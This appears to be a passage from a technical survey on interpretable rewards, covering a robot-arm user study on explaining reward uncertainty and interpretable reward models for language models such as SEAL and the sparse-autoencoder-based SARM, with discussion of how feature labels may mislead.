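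In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave extra demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after hearing which feature was uncertain. The robot always named the right feature, so the study tested the explanation, not the detection method. The learned reward improved only with the explanation, by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. It got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after watching the robot (p < 0.001 for both comparisons).

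Most of that advantage came from the attention levels. When the researchers ignored them and treated all demonstrations alike, the reward got worse by 0.017 even with the explanation. When they applied the attention levels in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The results therefore give little evidence that people who heard the explanation gave better demonstrations. The explanation still has a use, because without it the robot has no good reason to assume that the person was attending to the laptop.

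Most people who heard the explanation reported concentrating on the feature it named, while those who watched the robot often misidentified the problem. Workload didn't differ significantly, however. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. Some found it easier to correct a movement they had seen than to act on the name of a feature.

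### Reward models for language models

The reward for a language model often comes from a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers. It learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. The usual training method assumes that the probability of preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

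Such a model has no readable list of weights. One solution is to have people rate answers on several named qualities, such as helpfulness and length, train the model to predict each rating, and add up the predictions. This applies the idea of reward decomposition to one answer instead of a future course of action. The ratings are expensive, and a "helpfulness" score from a network still doesn't show what made the answer helpful.

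In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues study existing reward models instead. They divide the features of the preference data into targets, which represent values the designers want, and spoilers, which the designers don't want. They then measure the "imprint" each feature leaves on the reward model. This could reveal, for instance, that a model rewards length, but it can't reveal a spoiler that isn't among the listed features.

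#### A score made of discovered features

SARM, which Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, introduced, needs no list. The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations halfway through a language model, at the last token of each sentence. They then removed the second half of the language model and computed the reward as a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features:

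$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the end of the answer. This has the same form as the highway reward, except that nobody chose the features. GPT-4o named them afterwards from examples of text that activated them:

| GPT-4o's label | Weight |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 |
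| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 |

The readable form did not reduce accuracy in the largest version. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models rank answers correctly, compared with 71.8 for the best conventional model built on a similar Llama model. Two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2. Replacing the trained autoencoder with random weights lowered the largest version's score to 68.4, so the autoencoder's learned features improve accuracy.

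A sum of features is still hard to read. In the largest version, the autoencoder has about 65,000 features, and up to 192 are active for any one answer, so an explanation of a single score could have 192 terms. Showing only the largest few would bring back the problem that many small terms can together outweigh them.

A positive weight can also be misleading. "Calculations and programming" has one of the larger weights among the published examples, but two answers to the same maths question will probably both activate it. If they activate it equally, it adds the same amount to both scores and doesn't affect which answer is preferred. To explain a preference, we need to know how much each feature's activation differs between the two answers.

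#### Do the labels predict the score?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing a weight has the expected effect. They picked the feature that best distinguished preferred from rejected answers to safety questions, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored a new set of answers. Preferred answers to safety questions scored higher, and the scores of all other answers hardly changed.

The rise shows that the feature is active in the right kind of answer, since changing its weight only affects the scores of answers where it is active. The lack of change elsewhere is less conclusive, because the researchers pooled rejected answers to safety questions with all the answers to other questions. If the feature also raised the scores of some unsafe answers, the effect could disappear in this larger group.

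The labels fit the features loosely. The published examples for "ethical considerations" include a polite closing line that invites further questions, and those for "derogatory and offensive" include advice to live frugally, move often and use aliases. If the "ethical considerations" feature partly detects polite endings, the reward model may be rewarding politeness under that label, and a developer who raised the feature's weight to get more ethical answers could get more polite ones instead.

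Training could have widened such gaps. The researchers froze the autoencoder while the model learned from preferences, but they kept training the layers that feed into it. Those layers can learn to activate a feature for any text that people prefer, whatever the feature originally represented. This resembles concept leakage in bottleneck policies. GPT-4o wrote the labels after this training, so they describe the final features, but those may be less uniform than the original ones.

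The paper's main experiments don't test whether the labels predict the reward on new cases. Researchers could test this by showing people two new answers, with the labels, weights and strengths of the features that differ most between them, and asking which answer the reward model scores higher. A control group would see the same features with shuffled labels, because people can often guess which score is higher by judging which answer is better. The most useful test cases would be ones where the reward model favours the worse answer. If correct labels helped people spot these cases, developers could use the labels to find errors in the reward before training a policy on it.
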